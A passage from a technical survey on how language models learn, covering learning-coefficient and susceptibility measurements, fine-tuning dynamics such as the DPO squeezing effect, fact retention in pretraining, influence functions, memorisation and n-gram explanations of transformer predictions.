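They found a possible cause in another network, a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned to continue a linear pattern from examples in its input. Late in training, many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the internal state, shrank to zero. Many other weights could then vary freely because they no longer affected the output. The estimated coefficient fell sharply over the same period. The network's predictions improved on typical inputs but worsened on unusually large ones.

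### Separate measurements for separate heads

A single number for the whole network cannot show which part changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore introduced refined versions of the coefficient. The weight-refined version lets only one component's weights vary, such as those of a single attention head, and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined version measures the loss on a chosen kind of text. Both use the same definition of volume:

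$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

If halving the threshold leaves one-eighth of the volume, the coefficient is 3. Specifying weights that meet the stricter threshold then takes three more bits.

They applied these measurements to the 16 attention heads of the same 3-million-parameter architecture. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. A clustering algorithm given only the curves sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions, which the researchers had identified separately. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common token sequences.

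The model's two induction heads ended with nearly identical coefficients on its general training text. On computer code, one had a clearly higher coefficient than the other, so the researchers predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and examined the passages where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these passages contained more punctuation and special characters. This result supports the prediction, though it relies on the researchers' reading of selected examples.

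The same approach revealed a head that changed function during training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model. Such text contains only patterns that one layer can predict. From the third stage on, the coefficients of several first-layer heads fell on this text relative to ordinary text. At step 8,500, ablating one of these heads impaired prediction of one set of common sequences. By the end of training, ablating it mainly impaired prediction of closing brackets. Further interventions showed that a second-layer head had come to rely on the first-layer heads to match nested brackets, as in ("…").

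Wang, Hoogland and colleagues call this approach developmental interpretability. It aims to connect patterns in the data, the shape of the loss, the stages of learning, and the computations inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it as one of six orientations in current interpretability research. Proponents of the approach argue that a network's development from random weights limits what structures it can contain, much as an organism's growth from an embryo limits its anatomy.

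### Susceptibilities

The refined coefficient measures how tightly a kind of text constrains a component. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how the component would respond if that text became slightly more common in the training data. The paper calls this response susceptibility, a term from physics that can mean how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a weak magnetic field.

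Suppose a fraction h of the training data is replaced with code. Let φ_C be the rise in the overall loss when only component C's weights move away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as h increases from zero:

$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\; L_{\text{code}} - L\right)$$

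The average runs over weights drawn near the checkpoint. The right-hand side requires only the original data distribution, so researchers can estimate the response without training a new model. To get a susceptibility for one token in one context, they replace the loss on code with the loss on that token.

In an example with only two draws, the first change to a head's weights raises the overall loss by 0.1 and leaves the token's loss 1.0 above the average loss. The second raises the overall loss by 0.3 and leaves the token's loss 1.6 above the average. The covariance between the two quantities is 0.03, so the susceptibility is −0.03. Changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make this token harder to predict, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". They call a positive susceptibility "suppression", because it suggests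 that the head favours some other token.

These signs are relative to the average token. If a change to a head raises the overall loss by 0.2 but one token's loss by only 0.1, that token becomes easier to predict relative to the others, so its susceptibility is positive even though the head was helping to predict it. A head that "suppresses" a token may therefore still help predict it, but less than it helps predict the average token.

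Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head in the 3-million-parameter model on a large sample of tokens, then looked for combinations of heads that accounted for most of the variation. One combination accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It mainly reflected whether the heads as a group supported or opposed a token. The combinations that distinguished induction heads from other heads accounted for much less, so the evidence for separate functions comes from a small part of the variation.

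Evidence from training also suggests that these smaller differences matter. *Patterning* (2026) reports that giving some training examples more weight, according to the second-largest combination, made a small language model's induction circuit form earlier or later. The method assumes that gradient descent finds solutions that Bayesian learning would favour. Its success shows that a calculation based on the theory can identify data that affect an ordinary training run, but it does not prove that assumption.

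### Mapping a model's development

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to map the 3-million-parameter model at four points in training. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The researchers plotted the tokens with UMAP, which places points with similar lists of numbers near one another, and coloured each point by token type. The types included beginnings and ends of words, numbers, brackets, spaces, and repeated sequences that an induction head could predict.

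At step 900, the points formed a long, thin shape and their colours were mostly mixed. The types separated rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000. As the induction circuit formed, repeated sequences moved to one side and the shape became thicker. By the end of training, each type occupied its own region.

Spaces, tabs and line breaks formed a protrusion that the researchers named the "spacing fin". They had not noticed it in earlier studies of the same model, and they link it to attention heads that count spacing tokens. The finding may be less relevant to other models, because this model's tokeniser had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and often treated spaces as separate tokens.

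Wang, Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more runs with different starting weights and batch orders. The same types of token tended to appear in the same parts of the map, and the maps developed in similar ways, with some differences. This suggests that the broad layout doesn't depend much on the seed. But all four runs shared an architecture, a tokeniser and a source of text, any of which could explain the similarity.

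Two-dimensional UMAP maps can mislead because they do not reliably preserve the distances between widely separated groups and can make dense and sparse regions look alike. Wang, Baker and colleagues reply that they relied only on large-scale features that depend on which points are close together, both on the map and in the original 16 dimensions. They also plotted the average susceptibilities of each type of token over training, without using UMAP, and these averages changed quickly over the same period as the maps.

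*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using UMAP only for illustration. The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in the finished 14-million-parameter Pythia model and connected each token to its nearest neighbours across all dimensions. They then used an algorithm to search for clusters of tokens with many connections to each other and few to tokens outside the cluster. It found 510, and in most of a random sample of 30, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the members.

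The clusters depended on both the token and how it was used. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italic text fell into different clusters, while "will", "must" and "should" after a subject fell into the same one. About half of the clusters matched features that other researchers had found in the activations of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Gordon and colleagues caution that this shows the methods are consistent with each other, not that clusters and features correspond one to one.

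### Larger models

Much of the detailed evidence about development comes from the 3-million-parameter model. Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters from the 14-million-parameter model held together in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters did hold together, while random groups of tokens did not. When they searched the larger models for new clusters, they found fewer, between 241 and 358. Larger models may respond to more patterns at once, and their weights are harder to sample, so the lower number does not show that they have less structure. Gordon and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

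According to Ji and colleagues, other researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce a reward model's biases. However, running the estimator on a larger model does not show that the results describe that model's mechanisms.

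Ji and colleagues compared the shape of the loss with a mechanism they had identified separately. They used ablations and other interventions to find 26 components that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model uses to predict closing brackets. They then measured the loss around all 144 of the model's heads and feed-forward layers at every checkpoint, using only weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions. Within that range, the loss was almost entirely quadratic, so the learning-coefficient estimate added very little to ordinary measures of steepness.

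When a component's steepness changed, the effect of ablating it tended to change too. The typical correlation was 0.51 after allowing for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But comparing each component's steepness with the typical ablation effect across the whole model gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Much of the agreement therefore came from a trend that the components shared.

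At very high nβ, the estimate is closer to a count of constrained directions. This count was more specific to each component, but it hardly tracked how important the 26 bracket components became. Their effects grew mainly along directions that the data already constrained, which makes the loss steeper without increasing the count.

Components that do the same job are a further difficulty. The eight heads in the first layer could partly replace one another, so removing them all together did far more damage than the sum of removing each one separately. Changes in the heads' combined steepness correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them all together (0.03).

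How well the estimated coefficients agreed with ablation also depended on the text. In the finished model, the correlation between their rankings of the components was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the mechanism.

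## How does a training example change the probabilities a model assigns?

Three factors determine how training on one example changes a model's predictions in other contexts, as Ren and Sutherland showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). Suppose the model takes one small step on a context x_u, whose correct next token is y_u. Its log-probabilities in another context, x_o, then change by approximately

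$$\Delta \ln \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

where η is the step size. G is the error signal, the logit gradient from the first section: the model's probability for each token, minus 1 for the correct one. K measures the similarity of the two contexts. More precisely, it measures how far a weight change that moves the logits in x_u also moves the logits in x_o. A depends only on the model's current prediction in x_o. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by probability, so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

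In the earlier example, "so long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.443, so its error signal was −0.557 for "all" and 0.328, 0.148 and 0.081 for "the", "your" and "that". If the second context is "many thanks for" and training updates only the output layer, K is the dot product of the two contexts' final states. With a dot product of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2, each token's logit in the second context changes by −0.1 times that token's error signal.

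| Token | Change in logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | +0.056 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| the | −0.033 | 0.300 | 0.293 |
| your | −0.015 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| that | −0.008 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The model has become more likely to produce "many thanks for all" after training on a different phrase. The logit of "that" fell, but its probability stayed the same because the average logit fell by about as much. A dot product of zero would have changed nothing in the second context, and a negative one would have made "all" less likely there.

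In a full network, every layer contributes to K, and K changes as the weights do. To reason about many training steps, Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable, and they report tests that support this during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The assumption is riskier for pretraining, when a model's features and output layer reorganise.

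### How fine-tuning affects answers outside the training data

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of answers the models were not trained on, including paraphrases, answers to other prompts and random strings of words.

The preferred answers became steadily more likely, while paraphrases became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. Learning an answer raises the probability of similar answers through K, but it also takes probability away from every other answer. As the model learns the preferred answer, its error signal shrinks and the first effect weakens. Random strings of words have little in common with the preferred answers, so they became less likely from the start.

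A model also became more likely to answer one training question with the preferred answer to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model uses facts or phrases from an unrelated answer. Their evidence is that the probability rose, but the rise may be too small to change what the model writes.

### The squeezing effect

Pretraining lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, so its push against an unlikely token is always weak. Some fine-tuning methods push hard against unlikely answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, partly by pushing the rejected answer's probability down.

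Training a model to make an answer less likely reverses the usual gradient step. The rejected answer's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its answer's current probability. The table shows two separate examples of such a step, each with a step size of 1 and the same starting point. The first rejects the least likely of four answers, and the second rejects the most likely.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
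|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.806 | 0.596 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

When the step pushes D down, D's probability falls by only 0.016, but A's rises by 0.106. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, whose logits rise by much less than A's. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a model where only the output layer learns, the rejected answer always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other answers always becomes more likely. The effect on the remaining answers depends on the distribution, and they usually lose the most probability when the model is already confident and the rejected answer is unlikely.

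The last column shows why on-policy training, which uses answers generated by the model itself, can help. These answers tend to be likely, and lowering the probability of a likely answer frees more probability for the alternatives. Off-policy training uses a fixed collection of answers, often written by people or other models, many of which may be unlikely under the model being trained. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, extends the analysis to GRPO, an on-policy reinforcement-learning method.

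DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding text is the same for both, so the two pushes cancel for every token except the two that the answers use there. Later in the answers, the preceding text differs, so the pushes don't fully cancel. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

Their experiments fit the prediction. During off-policy DPO, all the answers they tracked eventually became less likely, including the preferred ones. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's top choice at each position in the preferred answers, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Longer fine-tuning before DPO, which makes a model more confident, made the probabilities of the other answers fall faster.

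To test a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be unlikely. The probabilities of the other answers then fell more slowly during DPO. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT picked this model's answers over those of an ordinary model 69 per cent of the time, and Claude picked them 60 per cent of the time. After six passes, the figures were 67 and 54 per cent. The slower fall is better evidence for the mechanism than these ratings, because the extra training could have improved the answers in other ways.

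### How a new fact rises and fades

A fact may appear only a few times in pretraining, with many thousands of unrelated updates in between. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models retain facts over such intervals in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints, using the original data and optimiser states. They then inserted passages on invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that the facts could not have appeared in earlier training.

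In one condition, the researchers trained a model on the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, they used a different paraphrase each time, and in a third, they trained it on the passage only once. They tracked the log-probability of a short phrase in three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and one that combined information from several sentences.

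Each time the model trained on a passage, the log-probability of the test sentences rose for a few steps and then declined. The peak was delayed because the optimiser uses a running average, which spreads an example's effect over several updates. The log-probability rose most for the copied sentences and least for the combined ones. Repeating the same passage produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but the model also lost them faster. After 2,000 steps, repetition and paraphrasing had led to similar log-probabilities.

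The larger model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one. But checkpoints trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than those trained on 170 billion, even with the same learning rate. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that longer training adds factual knowledge mainly because the model is exposed to more facts more often, not because it gets better at learning them.

To measure forgetting, they calculated the fraction R of the total gain that remained t steps after the last peak. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t:

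$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log \frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

If the logarithm is to base 10, as the scale of the graphs suggests, a decay constant a of 0.25 means the model loses a quarter of the original gain each time t grows tenfold. A model that still had 60 per cent of the gain after 100 steps would have 35 per cent after 1,000 and 10 per cent after 10,000. Chang, Park and colleagues call this a power law, although a power law would appear as a straight line only if R were on a logarithmic scale too.

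The table gives the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint at 500 billion tokens. The last two columns come from training with batches one-sixteenth of the original size.

| Test sentence | Same passage | Paraphrases | Same passage, small batches | Paraphrases, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrased | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combined | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

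Small batches made forgetting faster in every case. Paraphrasing slowed forgetting with the original batch size but not with small batches. At the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, the model forgot combined information faster after paraphrases (0.19) than after repeated copies (0.16). Chang, Park and colleagues use the slower forgetting after paraphrases to explain why removing duplicate documents from a corpus improves models, so the evidence for their explanation is mixed.

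Chang, Park and colleagues also propose a learnability threshold. If a model encounters a fact so rarely that it loses the whole gain from one encounter before the next, it never learns the fact, however long it trains. This could explain why models know little about obscure subjects. They extrapolated the threshold from the fitted line and expect it to differ between kinds of fact.

Intervals below the threshold can also limit learning. Suppose each encounter adds 0.5 to a phrase's log-probability, and 80 per cent of the total gain remains by the next encounter. The gain then approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.8), or 2.5, which makes the phrase about 12 times as likely. If only 20 per cent remains, the gain approaches 0.625 and the phrase never becomes even twice as likely. On these assumptions, the interval between encounters limits the total gain, however many times the phrase is repeated.

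### Predictions and corpus frequencies over training

Nobody can follow every example in a real corpus this way, but researchers can compare a model's predictions with statistics from the whole corpus. As the first section described, Izzo did this for Pythia using the empirical next-token distribution. Scanning the corpus to get the counts would take too long, so he used an index that quickly counts strings of any length.

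A string's position in the training text mattered little. Pythia's training data came in separate blocks, and each prediction used all the text from the start of its block, so a string was the complete context only when it began a block. Even so, the models' probabilities matched frequencies counted across the whole corpus better than frequencies counted only at the starts of blocks. They also matched counts from the middle of blocks about as well as counts from the start. What a model learns from a string in one position evidently carries over to others, though the whole-corpus counts also have the advantage of coming from far more occurrences.

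Izzo also followed individual strings through training. For a string with only one observed continuation, the distance he used is 1 minus the model's probability for that continuation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, this probability stayed near zero for many rare strings in ordinary prose, which could have continued in several ways. It fluctuated at intermediate values for rare strings in predictable formats, such as error messages. Izzo's explanation is that the model had not memorised these strings and was predicting them from similar text, so updates on other examples kept changing the probability.

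The 70-million-parameter model's predictions generally fluctuated much more. Izzo notes that this fits other work in which updates on different examples interfered with each other more in small models. Comparisons with the 12-billion-parameter model need some care, because Pythia's developers set the starting weights of the two largest models incorrectly.

A context that never occurred in training has no empirical distribution, so Izzo tested only strings from the training data. He did not use backoff for unseen contexts because it does not give the distribution that minimises the training loss. His comparison therefore leaves out most new prompts, where a model has to generalise. An induction head, for example, can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens that appears nowhere in the corpus.

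### Influence functions

Corpus frequencies combine the effects of many examples. An influence function estimates the effect of a single one, by asking how a model would differ if that example had counted slightly more in training. If φ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test sentence, the classical influence of training example i is

$$\text{influence}(i, \phi) = -\nabla \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

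where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian of the total training loss, the matrix of second derivatives. The calculation finds how far the best weights would move, then how much that movement would change φ.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and three training examples with losses ½(w − 1)², ½(w − 2)² and ½(w − 6)². The total loss is lowest at w = 3, the average of 1, 2 and 6, and its Hessian is 3. The third example's gradient there is 3 − 6, or −3, so counting that example more heavily raises w at a rate of 3/3, or 1. A test example with a loss of ½(w − 5)² has a gradient of −2, so the third example's influence on it is −2 × 1, or −2, which means that counting the third example more heavily lowers the test loss.

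The estimate is exact only for tiny changes. It implies that removing the third example would move w from 3 to 2, but w would actually move to 1.5, the average of the other two.

Neural networks cause a more serious problem because the formula requires a single best solution and an invertible Hessian. Even the earlier two-weight network has neither, since its solutions form a curve. Researchers usually add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make the calculation possible. The classical formula also does not account for the order of the data.

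Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used a Bayesian version that avoids the inverse:

$$\text{influence}(i, j) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\ell_i(w),\, \ell_j(w)\right)$$

Here ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the losses on two examples, and the covariance is taken over many sets of weights near a checkpoint, as it was for the susceptibilities in the previous section. If weight changes that reduce the loss on one example also tend to reduce it on the other, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative, which means it is helpful. The calculation works at any checkpoint, so researchers can track how influence changes during training.

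### Why influence can peak or change sign

Singular learning theory predicts that a model's most probable solution can switch as the amount of data grows. Near such a switch, the weights the theory considers plausible fall into two groups, one around the old solution and one around the new. The covariance then has two parts: the average covariance within each group, and a part that comes from the difference between the groups. If q is the probability of the new solution, the second part is

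$$q(1-q)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

where Δ_i and Δ_j are the changes in the two examples' average losses between the solutions. This part is largest when q is 0.5, and it is largest for the examples on which the solutions differ most.

Suppose the new solution lowers the loss on both examples by 2, and the covariance within each group is −0.2. At q = 0.01, the total covariance is −0.16, so the examples hinder each other slightly. At q = 0.5, the total is 0.8, so they help each other strongly. At q = 0.99, it is −0.16 again. Someone who measured influence only after the transition would conclude that the first example was mildly harmful to the second, although it had strongly favoured the transition that lowered the loss on the second.

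This argument assumes Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to ordinary gradient descent is the main theoretical gap. However, their toy model shows that the predicted sign change does not depend entirely on that connection.

The model is a two-layer linear network of the kind Saxe and colleagues studied. It receives the name of an object, such as "dog", "sparrow" or "pine", and predicts the object's features. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early on, training on "dog" helps it predict the features of "sparrow", because both are animals. Once the network has learned what animals have in common, its remaining errors are about how mammals and birds differ. Giving "dog" more weight in training then makes the prediction for "sparrow" worse, because it pushes that prediction towards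 the features of a mammal. This harm is greatest at about the time the network learns to separate mammals from birds.

Lee and colleagues checked these estimates by retraining. When they removed "dog" from the data and compared the losses at each point in training, they found a similar rise, fall and change of sign. They also removed an example only during short periods. The effect was largest when they removed it at the peak of its estimated influence, which is causal evidence that timing matters for this small network.

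They also measured influence between tokens in Pythia models, grouping the tokens into types similar to those in the susceptibility maps. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon hindered each other. Lee and colleagues interpret this change as the model learning to tell them apart.

The influence of repeated sequences on one another began to grow around step 128, kept growing for about 30,000 steps, and then declined. Lee and colleagues link this to the formation of induction heads. Step 128 is early for induction heads, though, because the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's predictions are closest to plain word frequencies at about that step. Some of the first rise could reflect a simpler pattern that repeated tokens share. The Pythia results are also averages over large groups of tokens, and Lee and colleagues did not retrain those models.

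In an experiment on a small language model, giving repeated sequences more weight in training as the induction circuit began to form made induction heads develop sooner. Doing the same before that point had a much smaller effect. How much an example contributes to a mechanism can therefore depend on when the model trains on it.

### Two meanings of "responsible"

Asking which training examples are most responsible for a prediction can mean two things, and Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse them. The question can be about the training procedure, in which case the answer is how much the prediction would change, on average, if developers removed an example, shuffled the remaining data and trained again. It can also be about how much an example contributed to a particular model's prediction, given the order in which that model's training run processed the data.

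Suppose two documents state the same fact equally clearly, but one appears early in a training run and the other near the end. Each adds 1 to the log-probability of the correct answer, but by the end of training only 0.3 of the early document's gain remains, compared with 0.8 of the later document's. The later document therefore contributed more to this particular model's final log-probability. Averaged over both possible orders, each document contributes 0.55, so a method based on reshuffling the training data should rank them equally.

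A training example's effect can mean its average effect over possible training runs or its effect in one particular run, and both are correct. Choosing data for future models requires the average, while investigating why an existing model gives a certain token a high probability requires the effect in the run that produced that model. The classical influence function cannot fully measure the effect in a particular run because it does not account for the order of the training data.

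Methods such as TracIn address that question more directly by adding up an example's estimated contributions at many checkpoints of one run. Lee and colleagues point out that opposite effects can cancel out in this total. If an example lowers the loss on a test sentence by 0.3 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later, its total is zero, the same as for an example that had no effect. The total may correctly describe the example's net effect on the final model, but it would not show how the example helped the model reach an intermediate stage.

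### When models memorise text

Timing also affects verbatim memorisation, in which a model can reproduce a training passage word for word. According to Biderman and colleagues, later studies with better methods confirmed that a model is more likely to memorise passages it encounters later in training. The developers of Pythia had predicted this, but their first experiments found that order made no difference. Another study cited by Biderman and colleagues found that measured memorisation rises sharply at the end of training, while models gradually forget earlier passages unless they encounter them again.

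Despite the effect of recency, models are most "absorbent" about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, according to a 2024 finding by Duan and colleagues that Biderman and colleagues report. For a full Pythia run, that is between about steps 14,000 and 29,000. A model has more unused capacity before then, but it may not yet represent language well enough to store exact passages. Later, other text may compete for the same capacity. Nobody has yet combined these possible explanations into a tested theory.

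The two results are compatible if absorption and retention are separate. For example, a model might fully absorb a passage 15 per cent of the way through training but retain only 20 per cent of the effect. Near the end, it might absorb another passage only 70 per cent as well but retain 90 per cent of the effect. The later passage would have the larger lasting effect, 0.63 compared with 0.20, even though the model absorbed the earlier one better. The evidence on absorption is mixed, however. Biderman and colleagues also attribute to Duan and colleagues the finding that later checkpoints memorise more readily, even when the text is unlike the training data. Chang, Park and colleagues found no improvement in how much OLMo gained from each encounter with a fact, but they compared only three checkpoints and could easily have missed a peak.

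Models probably never store an exact copy of most passages. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which models memorised text only after substantial repetition, and note that many passages that seemed to be memorised after one encounter were reconstructions of templates or common patterns. In one study, more than half of the interventions that made a model produce memorised tokens used only components that serve general language modelling. This overlap would help explain why attempts to delete memorised text often damage a model's other abilities.

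Researchers cannot yet reliably predict which passages a model will memorise, even when they know the exact order of the training data. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model predict memorisation better than fully trained smaller models do, but researchers who compared these methods judged them insufficient.

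## Can the finished model alone explain its probabilities?

Once training ends, a model's weights and the text it receives completely determine its probabilities. If w stands for the weights and x for the context, then

$$p(\text{next token} \mid x, w, \text{training history}) = p(\text{next token} \mid x, w)$$

because the training history does not enter the calculation. Suppose two runs ended with identical weights, but one learned to continue "so long and thanks for" with "all" in its first week and the other in its last. Both models would give "all" the same probability, and both would respond in the same way to any change in their weights. A complete account of how the weights turn contexts into probabilities would therefore predict every output, and no fact about training could improve those predictions.

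In a sense, the weights already explain the model's probabilities. Anyone with the 12 billion weights of the largest Pythia model can calculate every probability it assigns, but a list of that many numbers does not help a person understand those probabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that an explanation has to simplify. Researchers often look for a causal abstraction, which is a smaller causal model whose parts stand for groups of the original model's components and respond to interventions as those components do.

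The strictest definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss requires a complete causal path from input to output, which even induction heads do not provide. To explain why a model continues "ABABA" with "B", researchers would also have to explain how it recognises a repeating pair and how attending to the earlier tokens leads it to predict "B". Most early research on such mechanisms also falls short of the definition. The practical question is whether researchers can find and check a good simplification by studying only the finished model.

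### How far simple rules go

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often a simple rule reproduces a trained transformer's prediction. His rules are n-gram probabilities that can ignore parts of the context. Each rule covers up to seven preceding tokens, and for each token it either keeps it, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. In the earlier invented corpus of sixteen tokens, the rules for the context "the dog" include these:

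- Keeping both tokens gives "ran" a probability of 1.
- Replacing "dog" with a wildcard counts what follows "the" and any other word, which gives "sat" 2/3 and "ran" 1/3.
- Dropping "dog" counts what follows "the" directly, which gives "cat" 2/3 and "dog" 1/3.

For each prediction, Nguyen calculated these distributions from the training corpus and chose the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's output. If a model gave "ran" a probability of 0.7 and "sat" 0.3, he would choose the rule that keeps both tokens.

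He tested a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a corpus of children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of predictions on held-out text for which the chosen rule and the model had the same most likely token.

| Rules available | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent context found in the corpus | 56.7 | 43.9 |
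| Any number of the most recent tokens, up to seven | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| The same, with tokens dropped | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| The same, with wildcards too | 78.9 | 67.7 |

The TinyStories model predicted the actual next token 69.6 per cent of the time and the Wikipedia model 54.9 per cent, so the best rules agreed with the models' predictions more often than those predictions were correct.

However, Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer, except in the first row. A large enough set of rules would always contain a match. For example, a set with one rule per token, each giving its token a probability of 1, would agree with the model's top choice every time. Nguyen anticipates this objection and replies that such crude rules would be far from the model's full distribution whenever several continuations were plausible. His own rules came closer to the full distributions as he added more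 of them. But even with all of them available, about 27 per cent of the best rule's probability, on average, would have to move to other tokens to match the TinyStories model exactly.

Nguyen calls his results descriptive rather than explanatory. An explanation would have to predict which rule applies before anyone looks at the output. The gap of more than 20 percentage points between the first and last rows shows how much of the agreement depends on this unexplained choice of rule. The rules also leave out in-context learning, and they need counts from the training corpus, so they don't explain the probabilities from the weights alone.

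The match also does little to explain why some models predict better than others. After one pass through TinyStories, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.22 on held-out stories, compared with 1.43 for a 160-million-parameter model. Yet when Nguyen chose the rules by total variation distance, they matched the larger model's top choice 78.2 per cent of the time and the smaller model's 77.9 per cent of the time.

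### The case for studying history

Naomi Saphra, who also co-wrote the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, argued against relying on the finished model in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her argument is consistent with the weights determining the outputs, because researchers also want to know why training produced this mapping from inputs to outputs, whether another run would produce it too, and which of the structures they find are leftovers the model no longer needs.

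In one of Saphra's examples, words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have similar internal representations. This might mean that a model processes sentences hierarchically, building phrases out of words and sentences out of phrases. But closely linked words, such as "football" and "match", also tend to occur together, so co-occurrence alone could explain the similarity. Saphra considers the hierarchical explanation more credible because models learn local patterns first during training, and learn long-distance ones more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases.

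Biderman and colleagues add that an explanation of the training process can apply to every model the process produces, while an explanation of one model's weights may not generalize to the others. If different neurons detect indirect objects in different runs, then "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is true of one model but is little help in explaining language models in general.

Researchers also cannot tell from a finished model alone whether it did something better earlier in training. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for ten passes over TinyStories, until its loss on held-out text was rising while its training loss was still falling. He then tested checkpoints from the run, giving them only the last few tokens of each context. When they were given two or more tokens, later checkpoints eventually had higher loss even on the training text. He suggests that the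 model was memorising whole passages at the expense of statistics about shorter contexts. A researcher with only the last checkpoint could measure its loss on short contexts, but would not know that the loss had once been lower.

Someone who only wants to predict this model's outputs could ignore all these questions. The model's training history matters more to the dispute if researchers can use it to correct a mistaken account of how the finished model works.

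### Neurons that look important

In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to all the others. It is natural to assume that the network needs them to recognise cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this assumption using an index of selectivity:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

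Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else has an index of 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation cannot show whether a network has to learn selective neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network whose other weights developed alongside it. They instead added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss and trained 20 networks at each penalty strength. In ResNet18, a standard image network, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty.

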